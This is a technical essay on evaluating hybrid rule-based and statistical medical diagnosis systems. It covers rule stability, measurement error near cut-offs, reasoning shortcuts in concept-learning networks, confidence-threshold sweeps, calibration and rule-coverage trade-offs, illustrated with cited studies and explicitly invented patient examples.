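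The trade-off between accuracy and stability is sharpest in a study of seabird diets. With ten rules, SIRUS reached an R² of only 0.30, against 0.58 for a random forest. FIRE reached 0.59, but none of its rules appeared in every repetition. MOSS reached 0.57, and five of its rules appeared every time.

### Stable rules can be crude or wrong

The easiest way to get stable rules is arguably to make them crude, since an empty rule base never changes. Two of the algorithms that Lawless and colleagues tested on liver disease data produced empty rule bases, giving all 579 people the same label. They were right 71.5 percent of the time, more often than the random forest or any of the other rule learners in the main comparison. Bénard and colleagues score the similarity of two empty rule bases as 1, while Margot and Luta score it as 0.

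Restricting the cut-offs can also remove rules that matter medically. If a dangerous potassium level occurs in 2 percent of patients, SIRUS with ten groups cannot place a cut-off at that level, because its highest cut-off separates the top 10 percent. Bénard and colleagues found that using about ten groups hardly affects accuracy, but overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance on a rare group.

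The heart disease results show that stable rules need not be less accurate, but the loss of accuracy varies between datasets. On data about liver disorders, the error was 0.35 for SIRUS and 0.23 for a random forest. The objection is therefore right that stability should never be reported alone. An evaluator should report it with accuracy and with the precision and coverage of each rule.

A stable and precise rule can still be wrong in ways that resampling cannot detect. If a laboratory's analyser reads creatinine too high, every resample contains the same error and leads to the same faulty cut-off, which may then fail at another hospital. The rule about dialysis appointments would probably survive every retraining too.

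Conversely, an unstable rule may be true. The creatinine and haemoglobin rules displace each other when the model is retrained because both describe the disease well. If both hold for a patient, the screen could show them together, so the explanation would no longer depend on which rule was selected by a narrow margin during training.

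## Checking the facts that the rules read

A rule can mislead a doctor if a value in the patient's record is wrong, even when the rule produces the label, is precise on new patients and remains after every retraining. Some values, such as creatinine results, come from instruments, and others come from neural networks that detect findings in images or recordings. Instrument error matters mostly near a cut-off, but a network can get a finding wrong in many patients without causing any wrong diagnoses.

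### Measurements close to a cut-off

Patient70, a kidney patient in Wielinga and Heyninck's paper, had a creatinine of 1.3 milligrams per decilitre. The support vector machine predicted "no kidney disease", but the hybrid correctly changed the label to "kidney disease" because the creatinine was above the rule's cut-off of 1.2. A repeat test might have undone the correction, since the reading was only 0.1 above the cut-off.

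Repeat results differ because the laboratory gets slightly different readings from the same sample and because a person's creatinine varies from day to day. Wielinga and Heyninck give no figures for either, so the ones used here are assumptions: a standard deviation of 3 percent for the laboratory and 5 percent for the person. Together they give √(3² + 5²), or 5.8 percent, which is s = 0.076 at a creatinine of 1.3. The first reading is as uncertain as the repeat, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 × s, and

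chance that the repeat misses the cut-off = Φ((cut-off − first reading) ÷ (√2 × s)).

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. For patient70, z is −0.1 ÷ 0.107, or −0.93, so the chance is 18 percent.

| First reading | Same sample measured again | New sample on another day |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 17% | 31% |
| 1.3 | 3% | 18% |
| 1.4 | under 0.1% | 4% |
| 1.6 | under 0.1% | 0.1% |

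Rounding makes this worse. If the laboratory reports one decimal place, 1.24 becomes 1.2 and no longer satisfies the rule. The chance that patient70 would fail the rule on another day then rises to about one in three. The formula also treats all values of a patient's usual creatinine level as equally likely before the test. In a clinic where most people have healthy kidneys, a reading of 1.3 will often be a high result from someone whose usual level is lower, so the real chance would be higher still. An evaluator should replace the assumed percentages with figures from the laboratory's quality checks and from repeat tests on stable patients.

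Any cut-off separates some nearly identical patients, so this is not a defect specific to the creatinine rule. But the displayed reason, "creatinine above 1.2", is the same for a reading of 1.3 as for a reading of 6. If the screen also showed the patient's value, a doctor could see when a repeat test was worth ordering.

### Simulating repeat tests

An evaluator can measure the effect on the whole hybrid by simulation:

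1. Set a realistic error for every measurement. For codes and grades, use the rate at which two clinicians disagree.
2. Make perhaps 1,000 copies of each held-out patient's record and add random errors of that size.
3. Run the complete hybrid on each copy, including the statistical model, whose confidence may cross the confidence threshold.
4. Count the copies in which the label changes. Separately, count those in which the label stays the same but the reason changes.

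The separate counts matter. Suppose a rule base concludes "kidney disease" if creatinine is above 1.2 or if haemoglobin is below 11, and the screen shows the first rule that holds. An invented patient has a creatinine of 1.3 and a haemoglobin of 10.8. If haemoglobin varies by 3 percent, a repeat has a 33 percent chance of reaching 11. With independent errors, her repeat tests would turn out like this:

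| Repeat results | Label | Reason shown | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine still above 1.2 | Disease | Creatinine | 82% |
| Only haemoglobin meets its rule | Disease | Haemoglobin | 12% |
| Neither meets its rule | No disease | None | 6% |

An evaluator who counted only labels would report a change in 6 percent of repeats and miss the 12 percent in which the patient's diagnosis stays the same but the reason given for it changes.

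Errors in creatinine and haemoglobin can be correlated, though. Dehydration concentrates the blood, which tends to raise both values. If she drinks more before the second test, both may fall. The creatinine rule may then stop applying while the haemoglobin rule applies more clearly, so her reason would change more often, and her label less often, than if the errors were independent. The evaluator could simulate such joint changes using pairs of real repeat tests.

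The size and type of error should suit each condition. A disagreement of one grade can change whether the breast cancer exception fails, because it fails at a clump thickness of 7 but not at 6 or 8. Reporting patients near a cut-off separately also helps, since most patients are far from one and will make the average look reassuring.

### Digits lost in conversion

Software can alter a correct measurement before the rules use it. The solver in Wielinga and Heyninck's system has trouble with decimals, so they multiplied all numbers by ten. Creatinine of 1.3 becomes 13, the cut-off becomes 12, and nothing is lost. But one of their Ecoli rules has a cut-off of 0.38, which becomes 3.8. If the solver needs a whole number, the last digit has to go, and Wielinga and Heyninck do not report how the program handles it. The effect on that rule and its exception would depend on the method:

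| Original condition | If the program drops the digit | If it rounds (halves up) |
|---|---|---|
| alm1 at most 0.38 | holds up to 0.39 | holds up to 0.44 |
| gvh above 0.55 | holds from 0.60 | holds from 0.65 |
| mcg above 0.41 | holds from 0.50 | holds from 0.45 |

(The three names stand for scores calculated from a protein's sequence.) The rules alone classified 95 percent of the Ecoli proteins correctly, so the damage there was probably small. It could be worse in other datasets. The kidney dataset includes the specific gravity of urine, which runs only from 1.005 to 1.025. Multiplying these values by ten and reducing them to whole numbers turns them all into 10, so a numerical rule about specific gravity could no longer distinguish between patients. That might contribute to the puzzling 62 percent accuracy of the kidney rules, but nobody has tested it. A simple test would be to apply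 each rule to the original and the converted values and count the patients for whom the results differ.

### Conditions that hold by degrees

Fuzzy conditions, like those in the pregnancy system, avoid the sudden jump at a cut-off. Almughamisi, Abosamra and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy-Guided Hybrid CNN–ViT Model with Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Early Diagnosis*, calculate how far a chest X-ray satisfies a condition with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

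μ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(x − τ)))

Here x is the measured value, τ is a reference level and β sets how steep the curve is. For an enlarged heart, x is the area of the heart divided by the area of the chest cavity. The result μ is 0.5 when x equals τ, and it approaches 0 as x falls below τ and 1 as x rises above it.

The same curve works for creatinine. With τ = 1.2 and β = 22, a rise from 1.19 to 1.21 moves μ from 0.45 to 0.55, whereas a hard rule would go from false to true. With this β, μ also approximates the probability that a patient's usual creatinine is over 1.2. At 1.3, μ is 0.90, and under the variation assumed above, the probability for patient70 is about 0.91. Setting β to about 1.7 ÷ s makes the curve follow the measurement error for other tests too. Almughamisi and colleagues set their curves by radiological rules of thumb, so their degrees can't be interpreted as probabilities in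 this way.

The benefit can also disappear at a later step. Their system prints a diagnostic statement only if μ exceeds a minimum and the network's activity in the relevant region is high enough. For a single condition, requiring μ to exceed m is the same as a hard cut-off at

x = τ + ln(m ÷ (1 − m)) ÷ β.

With m = 0.8, the creatinine rule would have a hard cut-off of 1.263. A patient at 1.27 would get a statement but a patient at 1.26 would not, so the output would still change abruptly, only at a different value. Fuzzy conditions reduce sensitivity to small errors only if the system shows the degree itself to the clinician or passes it to the next calculation.

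The system gives each diagnosis a probability, but it calculates the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the only two candidate diseases both have a degree of 0.9, each gets a probability of 0.5, even though a patient can have both. Almughamisi and colleagues reject this type of calculation for their network's labels for that reason.

A smooth curve also cannot correct for an input that measures the wrong thing. For fluid around the lungs, x is the average brightness of a heat map over the lower lung, which indicates where the network found evidence, not whether there is fluid. The sentence template for this diagnosis still includes blunting of the costophrenic angle (the sharp corner between the ribs and the diaphragm), which the heat-map average does not measure.

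### Right labels from wrong findings

When a network detects findings and rules turn them into a label, developers often train the network on labels alone, because having experts mark every finding is expensive. The network may then learn findings that do not match their names. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, review this problem, known as a reasoning shortcut. Let f(x) be the findings that the network reports for an image x, f\*(x) the findings that are really there, and r the rules that turn findings into a label. The network has learned a reasoning shortcut if

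r(f(x)) = r(f\*(x)) for every image of the kind used in training, but f(x) ≠ f\*(x) for some of them.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) gives an equivalent definition using probabilities: the model fits the training labels as well as any model could, but its probabilities for the findings differ from the true ones.

Marconato and colleagues' main example is a self-driving car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light and confuses the two. Here is a medical version. A chest X-ray is "urgent" if there is fluid around a lung or air around a lung, and "routine" otherwise. The network has swapped the two findings:

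| Really present | Network reports | Label from the rule | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Routine | Routine |
| Fluid only | Air only | Urgent | Urgent |
| Air only | Fluid only | Urgent | Urgent |
| Both | Both | Urgent | Urgent |

All four labels are correct, but the stated reason is false whenever exactly one finding is present. The rule did produce the label, so the explanation passes the faithfulness check, and the rule is medically sound.

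A swap is only one of many ways to get every label right with the wrong findings. To keep the labels right, the network must report "neither" when neither finding is present, but in each of the other three cases it can report any of the three abnormal combinations. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to get perfect labels, and only one has the right findings. If each finding had its own detector that could respond to nothing else, only the correct way would remain, but in practice both detectors would take the same X-ray as input.

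Label accuracy cannot distinguish the correct network from the other 26, because all of them give the same label for every image. More images, error-free labels or a training set with all four combinations would not help. Marconato and colleagues show more generally that if different combinations of findings lead to the same label, a perfect fit to the labels does not guarantee the right findings.

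They also point out that shortcuts do no harm where only an accurate label matters. The swap would not affect a hospital that used the system only to sort X-rays by urgency, but a doctor who relied on the reason might prepare to drain fluid from a patient who has none. If the hospital added a rule that patients with air around a lung must not fly, the system would clear those patients and bar the ones with fluid from flying. Marconato and colleagues cite many benchmark tasks on which networks learned shortcuts, but they say it is difficult to estimate how common shortcuts are in real applications.

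### How to detect a shortcut

The most direct check is to have experts mark the findings in a sample of images and compare their marks with the network's output, one finding at a time. A complete swap would show up in the first X-ray with fluid alone. If the network misreports a finding in 5 percent of images, checking 59 randomly chosen images gives a 95 percent chance of catching at least one error.

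A few marked examples can also prevent shortcuts during training. Andolfi and Giunchiglia's network turns each image into a list of numbers and compares that list with the average list for the marked examples of each finding. On one handwritten-digit task, a single marked example per digit raised the F-score for recognising digits from 4 to 96 percent. Digits vary much less than disease does, so a medical system would probably need more examples.

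Where experts cannot mark enough images, testing the network on new combinations of findings may expose a shortcut. Suppose a toy rule says that an enlarged heart together with an obscured diaphragm indicates fluid around the lungs. If the two findings always occurred together in training, a network could detect only the enlarged heart, report both findings, and get every label right. It would then wrongly report fluid in a patient with an enlarged heart and a clear diaphragm. This test doesn't catch the swap of fluid and air, which gives correct labels for all combinations. To catch the swap, the evaluator needs a rule that treats fluid and air differently, such as the one about flying.

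Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) explain in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* that systems that learn their rules as well as their findings can go wrong in more ways. In their example, a system must tell whether the sum of two digits is odd, and the training pairs never have an even digit followed by an odd one. The system can get every training pair right by coding each digit as 0 for even or 1 for odd and subtracting the second code from the first, but this method gets every pair of the missing kind wrong. An evaluator can look for such gaps by listing the combinations of findings missing from the training data.

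Another approach is to compare several networks that all predict the labels well. If one reports fluid and another reports air for the same X-ray, the label may still be reliable, but the finding is uncertain and the screen should not present it as fact. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, since the networks may all have learned the same shortcut. This risk is real because models in experiments by Bortolotti and colleagues tended to learn rules much simpler than the correct ones.

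### How hard it is to rule shortcuts out

It would be better to prove before training that the rules allow no shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) studies how hard such a proof is. It treats the meanings of the network's outputs as unknowns, and the rules and known labels as constraints. The rules allow no shortcuts if the intended assignment of meanings is the only one that satisfies every constraint.

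They prove that deciding this is coNP-complete when each output must have a different meaning. Once found, a shortcut can be confirmed quickly by checking that the alternative meanings satisfy the constraints. Proving that none exists may require ruling out every alternative, and 21 outputs with 21 meanings allow about 5 × 10¹⁹ assignments. No method can be fast for every rule base unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Counting the shortcuts is at least as hard, and so is finding the smallest set of extra constraints that removes them.

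Testing every pair of findings for a swap is not enough either. Takemura and colleagues construct a case in which swapping the meanings of any two outputs violates the constraints, but rotating the meanings among three outputs satisfies them.

These are worst-case results, but searching for shortcuts was fast in practice. On eight benchmark tasks, none medical, an answer set solver took 0.3 to 0.6 seconds per task with a limit of 10,000 solutions. When each output had to have a different meaning, two tasks had no shortcuts, two had one each, two had several thousand each, and two driving tasks reached the limit. For the four tasks not based on digits, the researchers used only two to eight artificial examples as constraints, so a full training set might exclude many of those shortcuts.

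To remove a shortcut, their program specifies the meaning of one output at a time, much as an expert would by marking a finding. One driving task with 21 outputs needed 21 of these steps, no fewer than specifying every output would take. The other driving task still had shortcuts after 100 rounds.

Choosing carefully which outputs to ask an expert about can reduce the number of questions. If k shortcuts remain and each output has r possible meanings, the expert must answer at least log(k + 1) ÷ log(r) questions, rounded up. Takemura and colleagues give an example with four outputs, four meanings and seven shortcuts, where the minimum is two questions. They reach this minimum by always asking about the output whose possible meanings disagree most.

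### Speech recordings in Alzheimer's research

Singh, Tenali and colleagues (2026), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach for Explainable Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, compared automatically detected facts with manual annotation. They used 162 recordings of people who were either healthy or had mild cognitive impairment. Each person had one minute to name words starting with a given letter, or animals or vegetables. In their system, NeSyQuaKE, a speech recogniser transcribes the recording and a language model picks out the person's answers. Short fixed programs then calculate eight variables, such as the number of valid words and the speech rate. The system looks for general relationships, such as impairment reducing the number of words, and does not diagnose individuals.

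Singh and colleagues split each variable into high and low at its average. They calculated the share of high values among healthy and among impaired people, once from the system's values and once from the manual ones. Their error measure is the squared difference between the two shares, averaged over the two groups. Its square root gives the typical difference in percentage points:

| Variable | Animals and vegetables | Words by first letter |
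|---|---|---|
| Number of valid words | 7 | 21 |
| Switches between groups of related words | 4 | 17 |
| Speech rate | 4 | 8 |

A simpler program based on fixed patterns was off by 29 and 35 points for the number of valid words. The language model was clearly better, but its 21-point error is large for a basic count. NeSyQuaKE still reproduced every relationship that the experts had listed in advance, which suggests that matching general trends is a weak test of whether the underlying facts are correct.

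The measure also compares groups rather than individual patients. If the manual values put 40 of 80 impaired patients in the high half and the system put the other 40 there, the error would be zero even though the system had misplaced all 80. Evaluating a hybrid that applies rules to individual patients requires a patient-by-patient comparison.

Singh and colleagues' check of the transcripts is more informative about individuals. Correcting the transcripts changed the word count by an average of 4 percent for healthy people and 9 percent for impaired people in the animal and vegetable task, and by 8 and 18 percent in the letter task. The errors were therefore about twice as large for the people whom the test is meant to identify. In the animal and vegetable task, the gap between the groups was 9.0 words before correction and 8.4 after, so the errors slightly exaggerated the effect of impairment.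 A simulation of measurement error should use larger errors for impaired patients.

The researchers also had the language model replace rejected words with similar-sounding valid ones. This reduced the error measure by about 14 percent, but the model did not process the recording again. In the example they gave the model, "back" becomes "lack" in a list of words starting with L. If the patient did say "back", the correction removes a mistake that may be a symptom. The example also contradicts the accompanying instructions, which allow changes to real English words only at the highest confidence, 5, because it changes "back" at 4.

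### Correcting the findings in skin images

If the diagnosis depends on the findings, correcting a wrong finding should sometimes change the diagnosis. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *NeRD*, tested this with a language model that reads skin images. They learned rules from findings that experts had marked, turned the rules that applied to each training image into a short explanation, and trained the model to write such explanations followed by a diagnosis. For a new image, the model writes both parts, so the diagnosis need not follow from the findings.

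On 395 test images from a melanoma dataset, 81 percent of the diagnoses were correct, but 77 percent of the findings mentioned in the explanations were. An explanation mentions about six findings, so if errors were independent, all six would be correct in only about 20 percent of explanations. On a second dataset, 94 percent of the findings were correct, but five of the six in a typical explanation state that something is absent. Absences are easy to get right when most findings are rare, so an evaluator should also measure how often the model detects each finding when it is present.

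For the correction test, Yang and colleagues took the 73 melanoma test cases in which the model got both the diagnosis and at least one finding wrong. They replaced the wrong findings with the experts' (2.26 per case on average), gave the corrected explanation back to the model and asked for a new diagnosis. Accuracy over all 395 images rose from 80.8 to 85.8 percent, or 20 more correct diagnoses. The other 53 of the 73 stayed wrong even with the corrected findings.

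Those 53 cases do not prove that the model ignored the corrections, because the marked findings may not be enough to identify a melanoma. When Yang and colleagues ran the same test on a model that calculates its diagnosis directly from the findings, correcting the findings fixed only about 16 of 82 wrong diagnoses, which suggests that insufficient findings explain part of the failure.

Because the researchers corrected only cases with a wrong diagnosis, the design also guaranteed that accuracy could not fall. Yet explanations with correct diagnoses contained wrong findings too. The 395 explanations had six findings each, about 2,370 in total, of which roughly 550 were wrong. The 73 corrected cases contained about 165 of these errors. The other explanations, nearly all of which had a correct diagnosis, contained the remaining 385 or so, an average of a little more than one each.

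Nobody knows how those diagnoses would be affected if a doctor corrected the findings. An evaluator could find out by correcting the findings in a random sample of cases and counting the changes in diagnosis in both directions. The test would need a comparison group in which the model gets its own explanation back unchanged, because a language model may change its diagnosis just from being asked again.

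## Testing how the confidence threshold changes predictions and explanations

Even if every fact in a patient's record is right, the label and the reason for it can depend on a setting that has nothing to do with the patient. In a hybrid like Wielinga and Heyninck's, that setting is the confidence threshold T:

final label(x) = m(x) if c(x) ≥ T, and r(x) if c(x) < T.

For patient x, m(x) is the statistical model's label, c(x) is the model's confidence in that label, and r(x) is the rule base's label. The model picks the more probable of two labels, so its confidence should lie between 0.5 and 1. The rules therefore set no labels when the threshold T is 0.5 and all of them when T is above 1.

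Suppose the model labels a woman "kidney disease" with a confidence of 0.65, and the creatinine rule gives the same label. At T = 0.6 the model sets her label, and at T = 0.7 the rule does. Her diagnosis is the same at both thresholds, but the explanation "because creatinine is above 1.2" is true only at T = 0.7.

### Sweeping the threshold

A sweep recalculates the hybrid's output at many thresholds. It needs no retraining. The evaluator stores the model's label, its confidence, the rules' label and the true diagnosis for each held-out patient, and then counts the following at every threshold:

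- the share of patients whose label the rules set
- the accuracy of the rules on those patients, and of the model on the rest
- helpful overrides, which replace a wrong label with the correct one, and harmful overrides, which do the opposite
- contradictory explanations, where the model sets the label but the rules support the other one, as with patient22

The 200 invented patients from the earlier check had 20 overrides, so assume their threshold was 0.6. Sorted by the model's confidence, they might look like this:

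| Confidence | Patients | Model right | Rules right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 20 | 11 (55%) | 13 (65%) |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12 | 8 (67%) | 8 (67%) |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 18 | 14 (78%) | 12 (67%) |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 30 | 26 (87%) | 23 (77%) |
| 0.9 to 1 | 120 | 114 (95%) | 107 (89%) |

The sweep then gives:

| T | Labels set by rules | Rules right on these | Model right on the rest | Helpful / harmful overrides | Contradictory explanations | Overall accuracy |
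|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | – | 86.5% | 0 / 0 | 42 | 86.5% |
| 0.6 | 20 | 65% | 90% | 7 / 5 | 30 | 87.5% |
| 0.7 | 32 | 66% | 92% | 10 / 8 | 24 | 87.5% |
| 0.8 | 50 | 66% | 93% | 12 / 12 | 18 | 86.5% |
| 0.9 | 80 | 70% | 95% | 14 / 17 | 11 | 85% |
| above 1 | 200 | 81.5% | – | 16 / 26 | 0 | 81.5% |

The hybrid is equally accurate at thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7, but at 0.7 rules set the label for 12 more patients and there are 6 fewer contradictions. At 0.8 the hybrid has the same accuracy as the model alone, even though rules set a quarter of the labels. A clinic that values readable reasons might well prefer 0.8 to 0.6, but reporting accuracy at only one threshold would not show that option.

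### Where overriding helps

Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 affects only the 12 patients for whom the model's confidence lies between those values. The change is worthwhile only if the rules are more accurate than the model for those 12 patients.

If the model's confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70 percent of the time at a confidence of 0.7, the best threshold for accuracy is the one that equals the rules' accuracy on patients with about that confidence. For example, a threshold of 0.6 is best if the rules are correct for about 60 percent of patients with a model confidence near 0.6. More accurate rules call for a higher threshold, and rules that do no better than a coin toss on these patients should not override the model.

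The possible gain also has a ceiling:

largest gain in accuracy = share of patients handed over × model's error rate on them.

When its confidence is between 0.5 and 0.6, such a model is wrong about 45 percent of the time. Even if the rules never make a mistake, at least 4.4 percent of all patients must fall in that band for the rules to raise overall accuracy by 2 percentage points.

Small test sets make it hard to tell whether a threshold helps. At T = 0.6 the rules changed 12 labels, 7 for the better and 5 for the worse. If helpful and harmful changes were equally likely, 7 or more of the 12 would be helpful 39 percent of the time. Ten helpful changes would be fairly convincing, since the chance of 10 or more is about 2 percent. An evaluator should therefore ask for both counts, not just their difference.

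### When a missed disease costs more than a false alarm

Accuracy counts every error equally, but a missed kidney disease may do far more harm than an unnecessary follow-up test. Suppose that a missed disease costs 5 units and a false alarm costs 1. Splitting the hybrid's errors by type might give:

| T | Missed diseases | False alarms | All errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 11 | 27 | 91 |
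| 0.6 | 12 | 13 | 25 | 73 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 65 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 18 | 27 | 63 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 70 |
| above 1 | 13 | 24 | 37 | 89 |

A threshold of 0.8 now gives the lowest weighted error total, even though it produces more errors than 0.6 or 0.7. Going from 0.7 to 0.8 avoids one missed disease but adds three false alarms, so it is better only if one missed disease is worse than three false alarms. Clinicians have to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed disease. They may disagree, so it is sensible to calculate the totals for several ratios and see whether the best threshold changes.

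This reduction in expected loss may not require any rules. If p is the probability of disease, the label "no disease" has an expected loss of 5p and the label "disease" has an expected loss of 1 − p. "Disease" therefore has the lower expected loss whenever p is above 1/6, or about 0.17. The model could use that threshold instead of 0.5, and evaluators should credit the rules with the reduction only if the hybrid does better than this adjusted model.

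The same calculation shows that selecting patients by the model's unadjusted confidence can send the wrong ones to the rules. With these error weights, the decision is closest for patients with a disease probability near 0.17. The unadjusted model labels them "no disease" with a confidence of about 0.83, so a threshold of 0.6 never sends them to the rules.

### Whether 0.6 means 60 percent

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. Among patients given an 80 percent probability of disease, about 80 percent should have it. To check this, evaluators group patients by predicted probability and plot the share of each group that has the disease. On this plot, called a reliability diagram, a calibrated model's points lie near the diagonal. The table of confidence bands is a rough version of the same check, and the invented model passes it.

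Real models often give distorted probabilities. *1.16. Probability calibration*, in the manual for the widely used machine learning library scikit-learn, describes typical distortions. Random forests rarely give probabilities near 0 or 1, because they average many trees and a few stray trees pull the average towards the middle. In the manual's example, support vector machines are distorted in the same direction, but more strongly. Naive Bayes, a simple probability model that treats the measurements as unrelated, instead pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1.

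A fixed threshold therefore affects different models differently. If a forest correctly classifies 75 percent of the patients to whom it assigns a confidence of 0.6, rules that correctly classify 65 percent of them will lower its accuracy. For an overconfident model, 0.6 may be too low, because many doubtful predictions will have a confidence of 0.9 and never reach the rules. Wielinga and Heyninck used a threshold of 0.6 for all four kinds of model.

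A calibrator can correct the distortion by learning a curve that converts the model's outputs into better probabilities. According to the scikit-learn manual, it should be fitted on patients who were not in the training data, since a model looks more accurate on its own training cases than on new ones. The manual describes a sigmoid curve with two adjustable numbers, which suits small datasets, and isotonic regression, which fits a flexible step function but needs more than about 1,000 cases to avoid overfitting. None of Wielinga and Heyninck's datasets has that many cases, so the sigmoid would be safer.

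A calibrated model still needs a threshold sweep, because calibration describes how often the model is right at each confidence level but gives no information about the rules.

### Risk-coverage curves

Researchers use a risk-coverage curve to evaluate models that can abstain. "Coverage" here means the share of patients whose label the model sets, not the share who satisfy a rule, and "risk" means the model's error rate on those patients. For the invented patients, the error rate is 13.5 percent when the model labels everyone, 10 percent when it labels only the 90 percent for whom its confidence is highest, and 5 percent when it labels only the top 60 percent.

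A falling curve shows that confidence separates easy patients from hard ones. If the curve were flat, the threshold would be sending patients to the rules more or less at random, and tuning it would have little point. But even a steep curve is only part of the evidence for a hybrid, because it excludes the patients sent to the rules, and any system looks better without its hardest cases. The evaluator also has to count the rules' errors on those patients, as the overall accuracy in the sweep does.

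Given the curve, another option is to refer patients below the threshold to a doctor instead of labelling them automatically. In the lowest band, overriding the model with the rules works better than keeping its prediction, but referral might work better than either because the rules are still wrong about 7 of 20 patients.

### Choosing the threshold on separate patients

The threshold that performs best on one group of patients does so partly by chance. The hypothetical penalties at thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8 differ by 2 units out of more than 60, and one different patient could reverse their order. If an evaluator tries six thresholds on the test patients and reports the best result, that result will on average overstate performance on new patients.

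The usual remedy is to divide the patients into three groups, one for training, one for choosing the threshold and one for a single final test. With 303 heart disease patients, this leaves very few for the choice. Cross-validation inside the training data uses them more efficiently:

1. Set the test patients aside and divide the others into five parts.
2. Train the model and learn the rules on four parts, then record both labels and the confidence for the patients in the fifth.
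3. Repeat until each part has been the fifth once.
4. Run the sweep on all the recorded results and fix the threshold.
5. Retrain the model and the rules on all five parts, and test the hybrid once on the patients from step 1.

If 10 percent of the patients fall in the band that matters, the sweep then includes about 24 patients from that band, compared with 6 in a 20 percent test set. The evaluator must relearn the rules along with the model in step 2. Otherwise, the rules will have been learned from data that includes the patients used to compare them.

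Wielinga and Heyninck chose a confidence threshold of 0.6 in preliminary trials. If those trials used patients who later appeared in the test sets, the published results are slightly biased in favour of the hybrid. They report results only for this threshold, so readers cannot tell how much the results depend on it.

### Hybrids that optimise the rules' share

In Wielinga and Heyninck's design, the rules get only the patients who confuse the model. Other designers start from the opposite end and look for patients whom simple rules can handle as well as the model can. Wang (2019), in *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute*, applies the rules to every case first and uses the statistical model only when no rule fits. (This is not the Wang who co-developed FOLD-R++.) The training program searches for the rules that minimise

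error rate + θ₁ × number of rules − θ₂ × share of cases the rules handle.

The designer sets θ₁ and θ₂. With θ₂ at 0.05, for example, the program accepts one more percentage point of error in exchange for 20 more points of share. Wang prints an example for heart disease, here in simplified notation:

```
heart disease      if age < 35 and maximum heart rate >= 178
                   or cholesterol >= 234 and thal is not 3
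                      and major vessels >= 1
no heart disease   else if chest pain is not 4 and age > 40
model's label      otherwise
```

When one of these rules applies, it sets the label regardless of the model's confidence. The rule is therefore a faithful reason for the label, but not necessarily a good one. A maximum heart rate of 178 or more is normal for a healthy person under 35, so a cardiologist would be unlikely to accept the first line as a reason for heart disease, but the share still includes it.

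Wang measured how large a share the rules could take without any loss of accuracy. The ranges below cover the different statistical models that the rules were paired with:

| Prediction task | Share handled by rules at no cost |
|---|---|
| Credit card default | 89–91% |
| Reoffending after prison | 65–82% |
| Effects of violence on young people | 61–82% |
| Positive or negative restaurant reviews | 43% |
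| Readmission of diabetes patients | 10–26% |

No hybrid needed more than five rules. The rules covered the smallest share of cases in the one clinical task, where the statistical models were only 64 percent accurate on their own. The shares may also be a little too high, because Wang seems to have used the test data to find the largest share the rules could cover without reducing accuracy.

For the task about violence, Wang plotted accuracy against the share of cases handled by the rules. Accuracy is almost flat until that share reaches about 70 percent, then falls quickly. In one of these hybrids, a single rule handled 78 percent of the cases and labeled them all negative. Such a rule could be accurate just because positive cases were rare, so a curve like this should come with separate error rates for each label.

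Relying on rules can also lower accuracy considerably. On data about medical crowdfunding, a neural network predicted failed campaigns with 96 percent accuracy, while a hybrid whose seven rules handled 82 percent of the campaigns reached 77 percent. Part of that loss came from the rules having less data, because Wang limited them to information available at launch, while the network also had a week of daily data.

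*Hybrid Predictive Model* calls the best accuracy achievable at each share of patients classified by rules the efficient frontier. The frontier runs from the statistical model alone, at a share of 0 percent, to rules alone, at 100 percent. An evaluator can plot a threshold sweep on the same graph. For the invented patients, the sweep would pass through 86.5 percent accuracy at a share of 0 percent, 87.5 percent at 10 percent, 86.5 percent at 25 percent and 81.5 percent at 100 percent. A design above these points gives more patients a faithful rule for the same accuracy.

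Wang's search changes the rules randomly, so it is hard to obtain a particular share of cases handled by rules. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji, 2023) introduces HybridCORELS, a method that lets the designer set this share and guarantees that the rules it finds are the best by its own criterion. The paper reports that HybridCORELS matches, and sometimes exceeds, the accuracy of the statistical model alone while rules handle some of the cases.

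Ferry and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why a hybrid might be more accurate than its statistical model alone. Where the true pattern is simple, a simple rule is less likely to overfit than a complex model. Their analysis points to sending some cases, but not all, to the statistical model. The best share to send is smaller if that model is more complex and larger if there is more training data. They warn against taking the numbers literally, because they come from a loose upper bound on the error, so designers have to find the best share by experiment.

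### What a threshold of 0.6 could do in practice

With two labels, Wielinga and Heyninck's threshold of 0.6 means the rules apply only to patients for whom the classifier's confidence is between 0.5 and 0.6. In the kidney results, the rules raised the support vector machine's accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, and a gain of this size depends on very few patients. If the support vector machine was calibrated, the ceiling formula implies that at least 3.8 percent of patients, or about 3 of the 80 in each test set, were in that range.

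The rules did not change the k-nearest-neighbours results on any of the five datasets, possibly because no patient's confidence fell below the threshold. Programs for this method commonly use five neighbours by default and take the share with the winning label as the confidence. With two labels, the winning label gets three, four or five votes, so the confidence is 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0. If Wielinga and Heyninck kept the default, no patient fell below the threshold.

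Wielinga and Heyninck write that the model decides only if its confidence is above 0.6, so a three-to-two vote should go to the rules. But the program may have treated exactly 0.6 as sufficient. Rerunning it with a threshold of 0.61 would show whether it did, because every three-to-two vote would then go to the rules. If this explanation is right, 5 of the 20 pairings never tested the hybrid, and the unchanged results are not evidence that rules are harmless to this kind of model.

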